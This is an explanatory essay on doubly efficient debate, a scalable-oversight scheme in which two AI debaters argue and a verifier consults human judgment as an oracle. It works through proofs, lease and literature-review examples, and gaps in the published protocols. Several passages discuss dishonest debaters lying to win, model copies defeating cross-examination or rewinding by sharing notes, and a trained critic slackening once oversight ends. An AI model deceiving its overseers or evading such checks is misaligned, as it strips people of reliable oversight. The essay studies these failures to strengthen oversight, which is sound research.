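# Human judgment as an oracle in doubly efficient debate

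## Debate, provers and verifiers

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge decides which won. Doubly efficient debate is a mathematical model of this method. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) built it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. The model is called doubly efficient because the debater arguing for the truth needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the party that checks the debate needs far less. The model treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step.

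### Output too long to check

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which works only as long as people can tell whether an output is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a law or a commercial contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, meaning that competent people would judge it to be right. But paying experts to read a whole contract carefully would give the developer only one training label.

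An extreme case of unreadable output is a mathematical proof from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any person could digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody had to digest it, because the code was in Lean, a programming language with a small checking program that tests each logical step. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody must still confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* explained. Two organizations that maintain Lean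 and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That solution is available because mathematics has exact rules of inference. A contract has no such rules, so no program can certify that each clause means what the parties intended. The only available standard is the judgment of people who understand the contract. Debate is an attempt to apply that standard to very long work while using very little of those people's time.

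### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, written while they were at OpenAI. They distinguish tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can perform some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognize when done well, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. Some tasks are harder still, because even a worked-out answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be wrong, and then somebody has to point that out, and so on. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something the judge can settle.

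In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to some limit. Afterward, the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge would choose Bali if the debate stopped there. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, which would switch the judge to Alaska, but Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows only one path through it. If both sides choose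 their moves well enough, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as a novice can judge from the final score of one game of Go which of two professionals is probably stronger.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They consider it an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting. Later mathematical work makes the claim provable under assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

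### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists have studied exchanges of this kind, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. In the classical form, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a claim until the verifier accepts or rejects it. The prover has unlimited computing power but cannot be trusted, while the verifier has little computing power but always follows the rules. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability.

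Debate adds a second prover. In the notation of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover A claims that a computation outputs 1, prover B disputes this, and the verifier V then outputs 1 if A has won the debate and 0 if B has. Two numbers, c above one half and s below it, describe how reliable the protocol is.

- **Completeness:** if A's claim is true and A is honest, V outputs 1 with probability at least c, whatever B does.
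- **Soundness:** if A's claim is false and B is honest, V outputs 1 with probability at most s, whatever A does.

"Honest" means following the strategy the protocol prescribes. The dishonest side may use any strategy and take unlimited time. When c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as desired.

Soundness is a weaker guarantee in debate than in the classical setting, where the verifier faces a single prover and has to catch every lie without help. In debate, soundness assumes that one debater is honest, so it guarantees nothing when both lie.

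The definition also describes a game in which A's payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and B's payoff is one minus that probability. On any given question, the prover on the correct side therefore has a strategy that wins more often than not against every opponent. This is the reason to hope that self-play, in which a model trains by competing against a copy of itself, will favor true answers. However, no theorem about the protocol establishes whether training will find the winning strategy.

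As an example, Irving and colleagues consider a dispute over how many primes there are below some bound. Suppose the bound is 16 and Alice, in the role of A, claims there are seven primes, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, she must split the disputed range in half and state a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
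|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The verifier tests 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false and Bob can pick it. If she had started with the true count of six and kept answering truthfully, Bob could not have reached a false claim. Both guarantees therefore hold with certainty.

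The verifier does little work. It checks some additions and tests one number, and doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below a billion takes about 30 rounds. The debaters do much more because they need the true counts. For numbers of n binary digits, the steps required by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite grow roughly as 2 to the power n/2. Their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that an honest AI system has no such power, and their model requires that a debater be able to argue honestly with a feasible amount of computation.

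### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

"Affordable" has a standard meaning in complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. The contrast is with exponential growth. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2 to the power n is more than 10³⁰, beyond any computer. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. Whether a given number is prime is one of them. (Theorists call the set of inputs with the answer "yes" a language, and speak of an algorithm deciding the language.)

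The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, if the question is whether 8,051 has a divisor between 50 and 90, then 83 is a witness, and a single division checks it. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to *find* such a divisor on an ordinary computer, but checking one is still easy. NP is in effect an interactive proof with one message, in which the prover sends the witness and the verifier checks it. Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks whose results people can judge on sight.

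PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in n, even if it takes exponentially many steps. Counting primes is in PSPACE, for example, because a program can check the numbers one by one and store only the current number and the running total. Every question in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try each possible witness in turn and reuse the same memory. Most theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are different classes, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with perfect play and a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE, but they call this an analogy because they do not expect any practical learning algorithm to decide all of them.

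### Turing machines, transcripts and oracles

Counting steps requires a definition of a step. The usual one comes from the Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape of cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. In each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, and its rules determine what it writes there, which way the head moves and which internal state comes next. A Turing machine can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial loss of speed.

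The transcript of a computation records what the machine wrote at each step. A computation of T steps has a transcript of T bits, and the last bit is the output. If the machine is a language model following written instructions, the transcript is the text it produces as it works.

For example, a machine might read the input 1010 and record, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). Its transcript is 1, 1, 0, 0, and its output is 0. To argue that the output is 1, A might present the transcript 1, 1, 1, 1. The third entry is wrong because the count was odd and the third digit adds another one, making it even. The fourth entry also differs from the true transcript, but it follows correctly from the third because the last digit is 0. The false output therefore results from one false step, which anyone can expose by checking the entry before it and one digit of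 the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "relevant coordinates" for the earlier entries that a step depends on. Each step of an ordinary Turing machine has only a small, fixed number of them, however long the computation.

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can write a question on its tape and receive the answer in the next step. The machine still has to spend time writing the question out. Formally, the oracle O is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of some fixed length l, and M^O denotes the machine M when O answers its questions. The definition doesn't limit how hard the questions may be or specify how the oracle arrives at its answers. Theorists consider oracles for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can answer in every case.

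Transcripts work as before, except that the oracle's answer is a single entry that depends on all l bits of the question. To check this entry, a verifier must read the whole question and ask the oracle again, because nothing else in the transcript shows whether the answer was right. A problem belongs to NP relative to O if every "yes" instance has a short witness that a polynomial-time machine can check with the oracle's help.

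Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle. A contract clause, for example, becomes a string of bits, and the oracle answers "is this clause acceptable?" in one step. In practice the answer comes from people, who are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. So it matters what the oracle is supposed to know, whose opinion it represents, and how many times a verifier must consult it before it can safely declare a winner. It is also unclear how a verifier that puts a few questions to an oracle compares with the more familiar judge who reads the whole input and the whole debate before deciding.

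## What the human-judgment oracle is taken to know

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the oracle as a function O from {0,1}^l to {0,1}, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. A machine receives the answer O(z) to a question z in one step. The question length l may depend on the input length n, so a longer contract may come with longer questions. The definition does not include the people who answer or the time they take.

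M can combine several yes-or-no answers to get a finer judgment. For example, seven queries are enough to find a rating from 0 to 100. The first query is whether the rating is above 50, the second is whether it is above 25 or 75, depending on the first answer, and so on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret the machine M as a set of rules and instructions in natural language, and O as human judgment on the questions that come up while a model follows them. In one of their examples, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn writes a plan for reviewing the literature. The plan, which serves as M, is to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final-exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a prescribed statistical analysis. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment,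 so M queries O about each study. The statistical analysis is ordinary computation and needs no oracle.

The literature search may also need the oracle, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let O include any other outside feedback that reaches a model as a black box, such as search results, camera or sensor observations, and replies from an API (an interface through which one program requests data from another). Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, likewise let the oracle stand for human judgment or for a database such as the web. People fit the definition less well than a database, which fits it exactly because each question is an address and the answer is the bit stored there. Questions of 20 bits are therefore enough for about a million entries.

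M is the plan whose result A and B dispute, while the verifier V applies the rules of the debate. Both M and V can query O, but V never runs M from beginning to end.

### A contract, clause by clause

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a contract example in which human judgment decides whether each passage is right, and in the worst case that judgment comes from a judge in court. They want to give a model feedback on an entire contract while showing a rater only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

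Suppose a model drafts a lease of 2,000 clauses from a landlord's list of requirements. M could be a procedure that takes each clause in turn, queries O on whether it means what the list requires, and outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. One clause reads, "The tenant may keep dogs, cats and birds, in cages." The landlord wanted cages only for the birds, but the last comma makes it seem that the dogs and cats need them too. The question for O contains the clause, the matching item on the landlord's list, and the words "Does the clause mean this?" If the question is 300 characters long, at 8 bits each, l is 2,400.

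Running M in full would require asking raters 2,000 questions. In a debate, A claims that M outputs 1 and predicts a yes for every clause. B replies that the answer for the pets clause is no. The verifier asks a rater that question, and the rater reads one clause and one item from the list. If the rater answers no, B wins. Nobody has to read the other 1,999 clauses, because a single no makes the output 0.

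The same approach works for software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and traces the fault to a call to a library, a collection of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now check the version number without understanding the rest of the change. An automatic lookup could also do this, and the formal model of debate does not distinguish between the two.

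### Four assumptions about the answers

O is defined on every string of length l, so every question has an answer, even a question that is gibberish or that nobody has a view on. This is often harmless, because M sends O only some of the possible questions. An honest B can also object at the first false entry in A's transcript. The transcript matches the true one up to that point, so the rater receives a question that M really sends to O. Whoever writes M can therefore try to make sure in advance that people can answer its questions.

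This control is weaker when A supplies some of the material, such as a plan with a justification that M then examines step by step, because A's text then determines what the raters judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, Irving considers debaters whose strange behavior leads to questions very unlike those people normally receive. A rater who is reliable on ordinary questions may be unreliable on these.

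The model also assumes that O(z) depends on z alone. The answer doesn't change with who asks, what the rater has just read, or how many questions came before. Debate needs this assumption because the rater's answer to the verifier's question has to match the answer they would have given in the middle of a full run, which nobody carried out. In a full review of the lease, a rater would reach the pets clause after reading hundreds of others, and might by then be bored or suspicious of the drafter. In the debate, the rater sees only that clause. If the rater would answer differently in the two situations, the debate may give a different result from the full review.

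People bring things to a question that are not in its text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight. (Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.) Someone who has followed a whole debate and taken a side is therefore a poor substitute for O. A new rater for each question, who sees only the text that M prescribes, would be a closer match. This would also limit the effect of rhetoric, because a debater's remarks would reach the rater only if M included them in the question. But the rater would still have opinions formed before the debate.

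O may answer two phrasings of the same question differently, because they are different strings. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, to guard against human error. In the model, these precautions have to be part of M, including the phrasings and the method for combining the answers. Repeating the same string doesn't help if O is a fixed function, because it returns the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers vary at random, but each answer is still independent of the earlier ones.

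Search engines and sensors can also violate this assumption. Suppose M queries an API for an exchange rate, A records the reply, and the verifier checks it an hour later. The rate may have changed, so A could lose the debate even though it recorded the reply correctly. M can avoid this by including the date and time in the query, if the service keeps past rates.

Another assumption is that everything the rater needs fits into l bits. The definition sets no upper limit on l. If l were large enough to hold the entire lease, M could finish after one query, "Is this lease acceptable?", but the rater would have to read all 2,000 clauses. Making few queries therefore saves human time only if the questions are also short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues account for this by letting the verifier's running time grow in proportion to l. Short questions, however, leave out context that might change the answer.

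Finally, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. In the formal model, M decides a language L with oracle O if M^O(x) = 1 exactly when x is in L. The correct answer to the debated question is therefore whatever M outputs when O answers its queries. An answer O(z) cannot be wrong, because the model contains no other standard to compare it with. If all the raters misread the pets clause, their reading still counts as correct in the model.

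Treating the oracle's answer as the truth is reasonable for some questions. Whether a summary is clear to ordinary readers depends on those readers, and the meaning of a contract depends at least partly on how competent people would read it. But whether a bridge will hold a certain load does not depend on anyone's opinion. An oracle that stands for engineers' judgment gives the engineers' answer, and treating that answer as the truth requires a separate argument that engineers are reliable on such questions.

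Irving explicitly lists the separate assumption that a full run of M would give a safe answer. The debate protocol is only a more efficient way to get that answer. M includes the decisions about when to consult people and how to train them, so its designer has to deal with human error there. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this may be difficult in AI safety research. Much of that research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A debate about such a task could reproduce the output of M perfectly and still give an answer that its designers would reject if they understood the matter better.

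### Predictions and paid answers

In the formal model, the provers A and B and the verifier V can all query the oracle O. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' interpretation, a language model answers the provers' queries by predicting what a person would say, based on what it learned about human judgment in its original training and in debate training. A human rater answers the verifier's queries.

Even if the provers can predict the raters' answers, the verifier needs an answer from outside the debate to settle disagreements, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that A and B report their predictions honestly. A may correctly predict that a rater would reject the pets clause and still write down a yes. B's contrary prediction is no more trustworthy, since B is also competing to win. They insist on asking actual people because the purpose is to ensure that trained models make decisions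 that people would agree with.

In a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol, the honest provers run in time P_time, and the verifier runs in time V_time and makes q oracle queries. The provers' predictions count toward P_time because they take computing time. Only the verifier's queries count toward q, because only they require a person's work.

In the lease example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice debates, each about a new lease of 2,000 clauses, and the verifier asks one question per debate. If A and B each predict the answer for every clause, they make 40 million predictions. The raters answer only 10,000 questions, whereas they would have answered 20 million if they had run M in full on each lease. The human work stays the same if the leases become ten times as long, provided that the questions don't get longer.

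This way of counting is fair only if the provers can predict human answers without consulting anyone. If A had to survey people before each prediction, the protocol would still require the human work it was meant to save. The formal model avoids this problem by giving all three parties the same O, which amounts to assuming that the provers' predictions are perfect.

When people use the trained model, A and B still debate, but without human feedback. The user trusts A's output as long as B doesn't point out a flaw. The oracle then exists only as the two models' predictions of human judgment, and any assurance from real human answers comes from training.

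Training can also proceed without people answering the verifier's queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers often train a reward model, a program that learns to imitate human judgments from a limited number of examples. If the verifier consults a reward model, the answers it receives are also predictions, and q no longer counts the questions people answer. People then contribute only the judgments used to train the reward model.

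### Provers, written proofs and algorithms

Like a prover, an oracle answers questions that the verifier could not have answered alone. But a prover competes to win and can adapt each answer to everything said so far, so the verifier should accept only what it can check. The oracle has no stake in the debate, and the verifier accepts its answer as final.

However, a query to the oracle can confirm an answer without showing that the computation would have asked the question at that point. Chen and colleagues discuss this problem for a protocol with only one prover. Their verifier asks the prover for an entry from the list of questions that the computation puts to the oracle, and the prover sends back a question and its answer. The verifier can check the answer with one query. But a prover defending the faulty lease could send a harmless clause that is not in the lease, along with a truthful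 yes. The verifier therefore needs another way to check where the question came from.

Reading selected parts of a written proof also looks like querying an oracle. Under the PCP theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, a prover can encode a witness for any problem in NP so that a verifier can meaningfully test it by reading just three randomly chosen bits. The verifier in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also reads selected bits, from the input and the debaters' messages.

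In both cases, a query reads a bit that somebody has already written. If an untrusted prover wrote the bit, it may be false. But the prover had to fix the text before the verifier chose where to look, so the verifier may be able to expose the lie by comparing the bit with other parts of the text. The oracle's answers are correct by definition and need no such comparison, but somebody produces each one only after the verifier composes the question. A complete list of answers would need an entry for each of the 2^l possible questions, which is more than 10⁷²⁰ entries for the 2,400-bit questions about the lease.

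The oracle also differs from a known algorithm, even though a verifier can trust both. Human judgment may be an algorithm that runs in the brain, but nobody has its code. When A and B disagree about the output of a known 1,000-step program, they can keep halving the disputed stretch, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, until one step is left for the verifier to check. A query O(z) is atomic, meaning that they cannot divide a dispute about it into smaller disputes, because they have only the question and a claimed answer, with no intermediate state to examine.

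Chen and colleagues point out that the classical methods for checking a single untrusted prover assume an exact mathematical description of the computation, such as a Turing machine. No such description exists for a rater's judgment. A real rater could explain an answer, but the explanation would not be part of O. To use it, M would have to turn it into further yes-or-no questions.

### Three hard questions

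Suppose the lease limits the landlord's liability for accidents, and M asks whether the limit is valid under local housing law. Most raters will not know, but a housing lawyer will. Since O has only one answer, the developer must decide whose judgment it represents. If it represents the lawyer's, the verifier must be able to reach a suitable lawyer whenever such a question comes up, and A and B must predict what the lawyer would say. The query still counts as one step, whether the lawyer needs a minute or a week. If correctness depends on a judge in court, as in the worst case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, one step could take years.

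M might not need the lawyer if it breaks the question into smaller ones. A layperson can check whether a statute contains a certain sentence, and perhaps whether the clause contradicts it. M becomes longer, but the debaters do most of the extra work. This works only if the legal reasoning divides into steps that a layperson can judge correctly one at a time, which is unlikely when the answer depends on experience with how courts treat similar cases.

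Another difficulty arises when the answer depends on a distant clause. Clause 212 allows the tenant to sublet to any "Affiliate", and clause 3 defines that word. A rater who sees only clause 212 will rely on the word's ordinary meaning. The formal model can accommodate the missing text, because an oracle's answer can depend on up to l earlier entries anywhere in the transcript. M could copy the definition of each capitalized term into the question. The model requires that M include everything the rater needs and that it all fit into l bits.

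Unexpected dependencies are harder to plan for. Suppose clause 590 says that nothing elsewhere in the lease permits subletting. If M doesn't attach clause 590 to the question about clause 212, the rater will approve clause 212. B may see the contradiction immediately and still lose, because A carried out M correctly and B has no false entry to point to. The relevant coordinates of a step are only the entries that M reads, even if a careful lawyer would want to read more, so debate can expose mistakes in carrying out M but not omissions in M itself.

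A more cautious M could ask whether each pair of clauses conflicts. For 2,000 clauses, that means 1,999,000 questions. The verifier would still need to ask only a few of them, but the debaters would have to predict about a thousand times as many answers as before. To catch problems that show up only when three clauses are read together, M would have to ask about over 1.3 billion combinations.

The last kind of question is one that nobody can answer. For example, M might query O about whether courts fifty years from now will take the word "vehicle" in the lease to include machines that don't yet exist. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a more serious case, in which AI systems propose ways to make AI safe and support them with arguments that people may be unable to evaluate. O still returns 0 or 1, and theorems about O remain true because the definition allows questions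 of any difficulty, but the verifier has nobody to ask. Applying the theorems in practice requires assuming that M never depends on such a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict their results to computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript.

Whoever writes M can sometimes word a question so that a puzzled rater can answer it honestly. For example, the answer to "Is it clear that this step is correct?" is no when nobody can tell. But the wording also determines how M treats unclear cases. The caffeine plan discards studies with *clear* flaws, so a study that nobody can assess stays in the review. In another version of the example, the model has to propose and justify its own plan, and M checks that every step is *clearly* correct, so a step that nobody can assess counts against the plan. The second wording is safer, but it makes M reject a sound plan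 if its justification is too difficult for people to follow.

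## Settling a debate with one human answer

Even when people can answer every question that M puts to the oracle, there may be too many questions. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 abstracts of studies on caffeine and wants to know whether at least 400 of them bear on how college students learn. M takes the abstracts in order, queries O about each one, and adds one to a running count after every yes. It outputs 1 if the final count is at least 400. A full run needs 1,000 human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two debate protocols that settle a dispute about the output with at most one human answer.

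In what follows, the true count is 399, so the correct output is 0. A claims that the output is 1 and is wrong by a single abstract.

### What the protocol has to guarantee

In a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol (Definition 4.1 of the doubly efficient debate paper), the honest strategies for debaters A and B run in time P_time, while the verifier V runs in time V_time and makes q oracle queries. The protocol decides a language L if V outputs 1 with probability at least c when x is in L and A is honest (completeness), and with probability at most s when x is not in L and B is honest (soundness), where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. The opponent has no time limit in either case.

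The designer of a protocol specifies the honest strategies and can count their steps, but cannot control dishonest ones. If the guarantee held only against opponents below some level of computing power, a stronger model might win by lying, and training would then reward lying. The honest side needs a limit on its steps because a real model cannot use a strategy that takes too long to run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the definition as formalizing the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

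A debate is doubly efficient when P_time is polynomial in the input length n, V_time grows at most linearly with n and with the question length l, and q grows more slowly than n. Ideally, q is constant.

Chen and colleagues list equal computational ability as one of debate's assumptions about the two models. Under the weaker requirement in Definition 4.1, the honest prover must be able to run M and predict O's answers, but its opponent may be far more powerful.

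### Halving the run

The first protocol works like the dispute about primes, except that A and B divide the run of a machine instead of a range of numbers. A configuration consists of the machine's tape contents, head position and internal state at one moment. A begins by claiming that M, started on x, ends after T steps in a configuration with output 1. Each round goes as follows.

1. A states the configuration that M is supposedly in halfway through the disputed stretch.
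2. B says which half contains an error.
3. That half becomes the disputed stretch for the next round.

When only one step is left, V checks that A's configurations are well formed and that the last two are one correct step of M apart. If that step is an oracle query, V puts the question to O. (The printed protocol has a slip: its labels send the debate to the half that B did not accuse. The proof makes the intention clear.)

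Suppose each abstract is one line of about 120 characters, or 960 bits. M needs roughly 1,000 steps per abstract, mostly to write out the question, and about a million steps in total. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the debaters reach a single step after 20 rounds. Full-length abstracts of 1,500 characters would raise the total to about 12 million steps but add only four rounds.

Suppose A has recorded a yes for abstract 612, where raters would say no. The first midpoint falls near abstract 500. A's count is still correct there, so B picks the second half. The next midpoint is near abstract 750, where A's count is one too high, so B picks the stretch before it. Ten rounds narrow the dispute to about one abstract, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and ten more narrow it to one step in handling that abstract. That step is the query. V asks a rater about abstract 612, the rater says no, and B wins.

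To prove completeness, suppose M(x) = 1. An honest A runs M once and reports the true configurations. Both halves are then correct in every round, so the last step passes V's check whichever half B picks each time.

For soundness, suppose M(x) = 0, so A's opening claim is false. If A's claims about both halves of a disputed stretch were true, its claim about the whole stretch would be true too, so when the claim about a stretch is false, the claim about at least one half must be false. B can find that half by running M from the start of the stretch to the midpoint. If the result differs from A's configuration there, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. A therefore has to defend a false claim in every round until the dispute is down to a single step, where V finds the error.

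Theorem 5.1 shows that if M runs in time T and uses S cells of memory, the protocol is a (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))-debate protocol with c = 1 and s = 0. Here O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of" and doesn't refer to the oracle, so O(1) is a fixed number of queries, which in this protocol is one. B reruns at most T steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on, for a total of less than 2T. The extra factor of log T comes from tracking the head's position, a number about log T bits long. V reads about log T configurations of size S. The best known protocol with a single prover and no oracle needs verifier time that grows with S².

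Whether V saves any computing time depends on S. Theorists who measure memory usually keep the input on a separate read-only tape. Under that convention, a configuration in the example contains one question, the count and a few positions, which take up about 1,000 bits, and V reads about 20,000 bits in total. If each configuration also contained all the abstracts, V would read about 19 million bits, which is more than M's whole run, and the protocol would save only human answers.

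### Cross-examination

The second protocol removes the dependence on S and needs only one message from each side. It relies on a rule called cross-examination, which lets A, B and V question independent copies of either debater that cannot communicate with one another. The rule also lets V read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this natural for language models, because a developer can run several copies of a model, or query the same copy again with the earlier messages removed. A lie should be harder to keep consistent across copies that have not seen each other's answers.

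Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, but with a single prover, which the verifier resets to a saved state between questions. They warn that the guarantee fails if the model can keep notes that the reset does not erase. Copies in a cross-examination would likewise stop being independent if they could share notes.

The protocol has three steps.

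1. A writes out the whole transcript of M on x.
2. B names one entry t that is supposedly wrong, along with the relevant coordinates I(t), the earlier entries that M reads when it computes entry t.
3. V reads those entries and checks whether entry t follows from them. If it does, V outputs 1. Otherwise V outputs 0.

V never reads the rest of the transcript or questions any copies, so this protocol uses only the permission to read selectively. Whether V needs to consult a person depends on the kind of lie.

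| False entry in A's transcript | What V compares | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| A yes for abstract 612, where raters say no | The recorded answer with a rater's answer to the same question | 1 |
| After a yes for abstract 530, the count goes from 211 to 213 | The old count, the recorded answer and the new count | 0 |
| "Mice" in abstract 87 becomes "students" in the question | The abstract with the copied text | 0 |

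(In a bit-by-bit transcript, each of these would take up several entries, and B would name one of them.) In the second case, all 1,000 recorded answers may be true, but the extra one still lifts the total to 400. In the third case, B has to dispute the copying. A rater who sees the altered question may rightly answer yes, so B would lose by disputing the answer.

To show completeness, suppose M(x) = 1 and A writes the true transcript. Every entry then follows from the entries that M read, and V accepts A's claim whatever location B names. A dishonest B can still take up the rater's time by disputing a correct answer, but the rater only has to give one answer.

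For soundness, suppose M(x) = 0. The true transcript ends in 0 and A's ends in 1, so they first differ at some entry. A's earlier entries are all correct, including the ones M read to compute this entry, so A's entry cannot follow from them. B runs M, compares the two transcripts and names that entry. V checks it and outputs 0.

Theorem 5.3 gives the complexity bounds as (O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1)). Each prover runs M once. V reads at most about l entries, the number a query needs, and each location takes about log T bits to write. In the example, V reads 960 locations of 20 bits each, or 19,200 bits. With a million abstracts, each location would take about 30 bits, so V would read 28,800 bits, or 50% more. A and B would each predict a thousand times as many answers.

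The printed protocol has two gaps. First, V never checks that the transcript ends in 1, so A could submit the true transcript of a run that ended in 0, B would have no false entry to name, and V would accept. Reading the last bit fixes this. Second, B supplies the coordinates I(t), and the proof of completeness does not cover a B that supplies the wrong ones. Such a B could accuse A of misreporting the answer for abstract 612 and direct V to the text of abstract 613. V therefore needs its own way to tell which entries matter. This is easy in the example, because M always stores the question for a given abstract in the same place. For machines in general, a standard conversion makes the head follow a route that depends only on the step number, but it makes the run somewhat longer.

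The example is as sensitive as possible, because one wrong answer out of 1,000 reverses the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case in which Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. Bob must check all 50, since one bad paper would overturn the majority. Sensitivity does no harm in the cross-examination protocol because B can feasibly predict every answer. Bob has a harder task, because each paper may need a further debate before a person can judge it.

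### When A also proposes the solution

So far the researcher has supplied M, and A has only had to report what M does. Often A must also find a solution. Suppose the researcher lists 40 outcomes, such as memory and exam grades, and asks whether any set of 12 from the 1,000 abstracts covers them all. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 abstracts. But if A names 12 and says which one covers each outcome, 40 questions to O are enough to check the list.

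A's list is an NP witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol by having A first state a witness w. The debaters then use the cross-examination protocol on the machine M that checks witnesses, with x and w as input. B might object that abstract 340 contains nothing about memory, and V would ask a rater only whether that is true.

This works for every language in NP relative to O (Theorem 7.1). If x is in L, an honest A states a valid witness, and completeness follows from Theorem 5.3. If x is not in L, M(x, w) = 0 for every w that A could propose, and B wins as before. The theorem lists the provers' time as O(T), but its proof supports only O(T log T), because it takes its bounds from Theorem 5.3. The verifier's bounds are the same as in that theorem.

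The provers' time does not include finding the witness w, because the definition gives it to the honest provers at the start. For some problems, finding w is much harder than the debate, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any model can find it. B's win shows only that A's list fails, and some other list of 12 might have worked. A model that cannot find a good solution loses just as a model that makes one up does.

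### What "constant" human judgment costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that any polynomial-time computation can be verified with "only a constant amount of human judgement". The constant applies to a single debate. Training takes many debates, so the total number of human answers is the number of debates multiplied by the number of queries in each.

Suppose training takes a million debates about sets of 1,000 abstracts, and a rater needs two minutes for each question. If every debate ends in a query, the raters work for about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Running M in full each time would take about 20,000 years. But the bill still grows with the number of debates, and none of the three theorems limits how many debates a model needs before it plays well. (The number of bits that V reads is another cost, which *Debate is efficient with your time* measures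 separately.)

The actual cost may be lower, because a dispute about the count or the copying doesn't need a rater. It may also be higher if the developer has several people answer each question, but neither factor changes how the cost grows.

After training, no human answers are collected, so nobody checks B's objections against a real rater's answer. B will then block good answers if it objects without reason and let bad ones through if it misses errors. Either habit would have made B lose some debates during training, but neither carries a penalty after training, so the arrangement relies on B continuing to play as it did in training.

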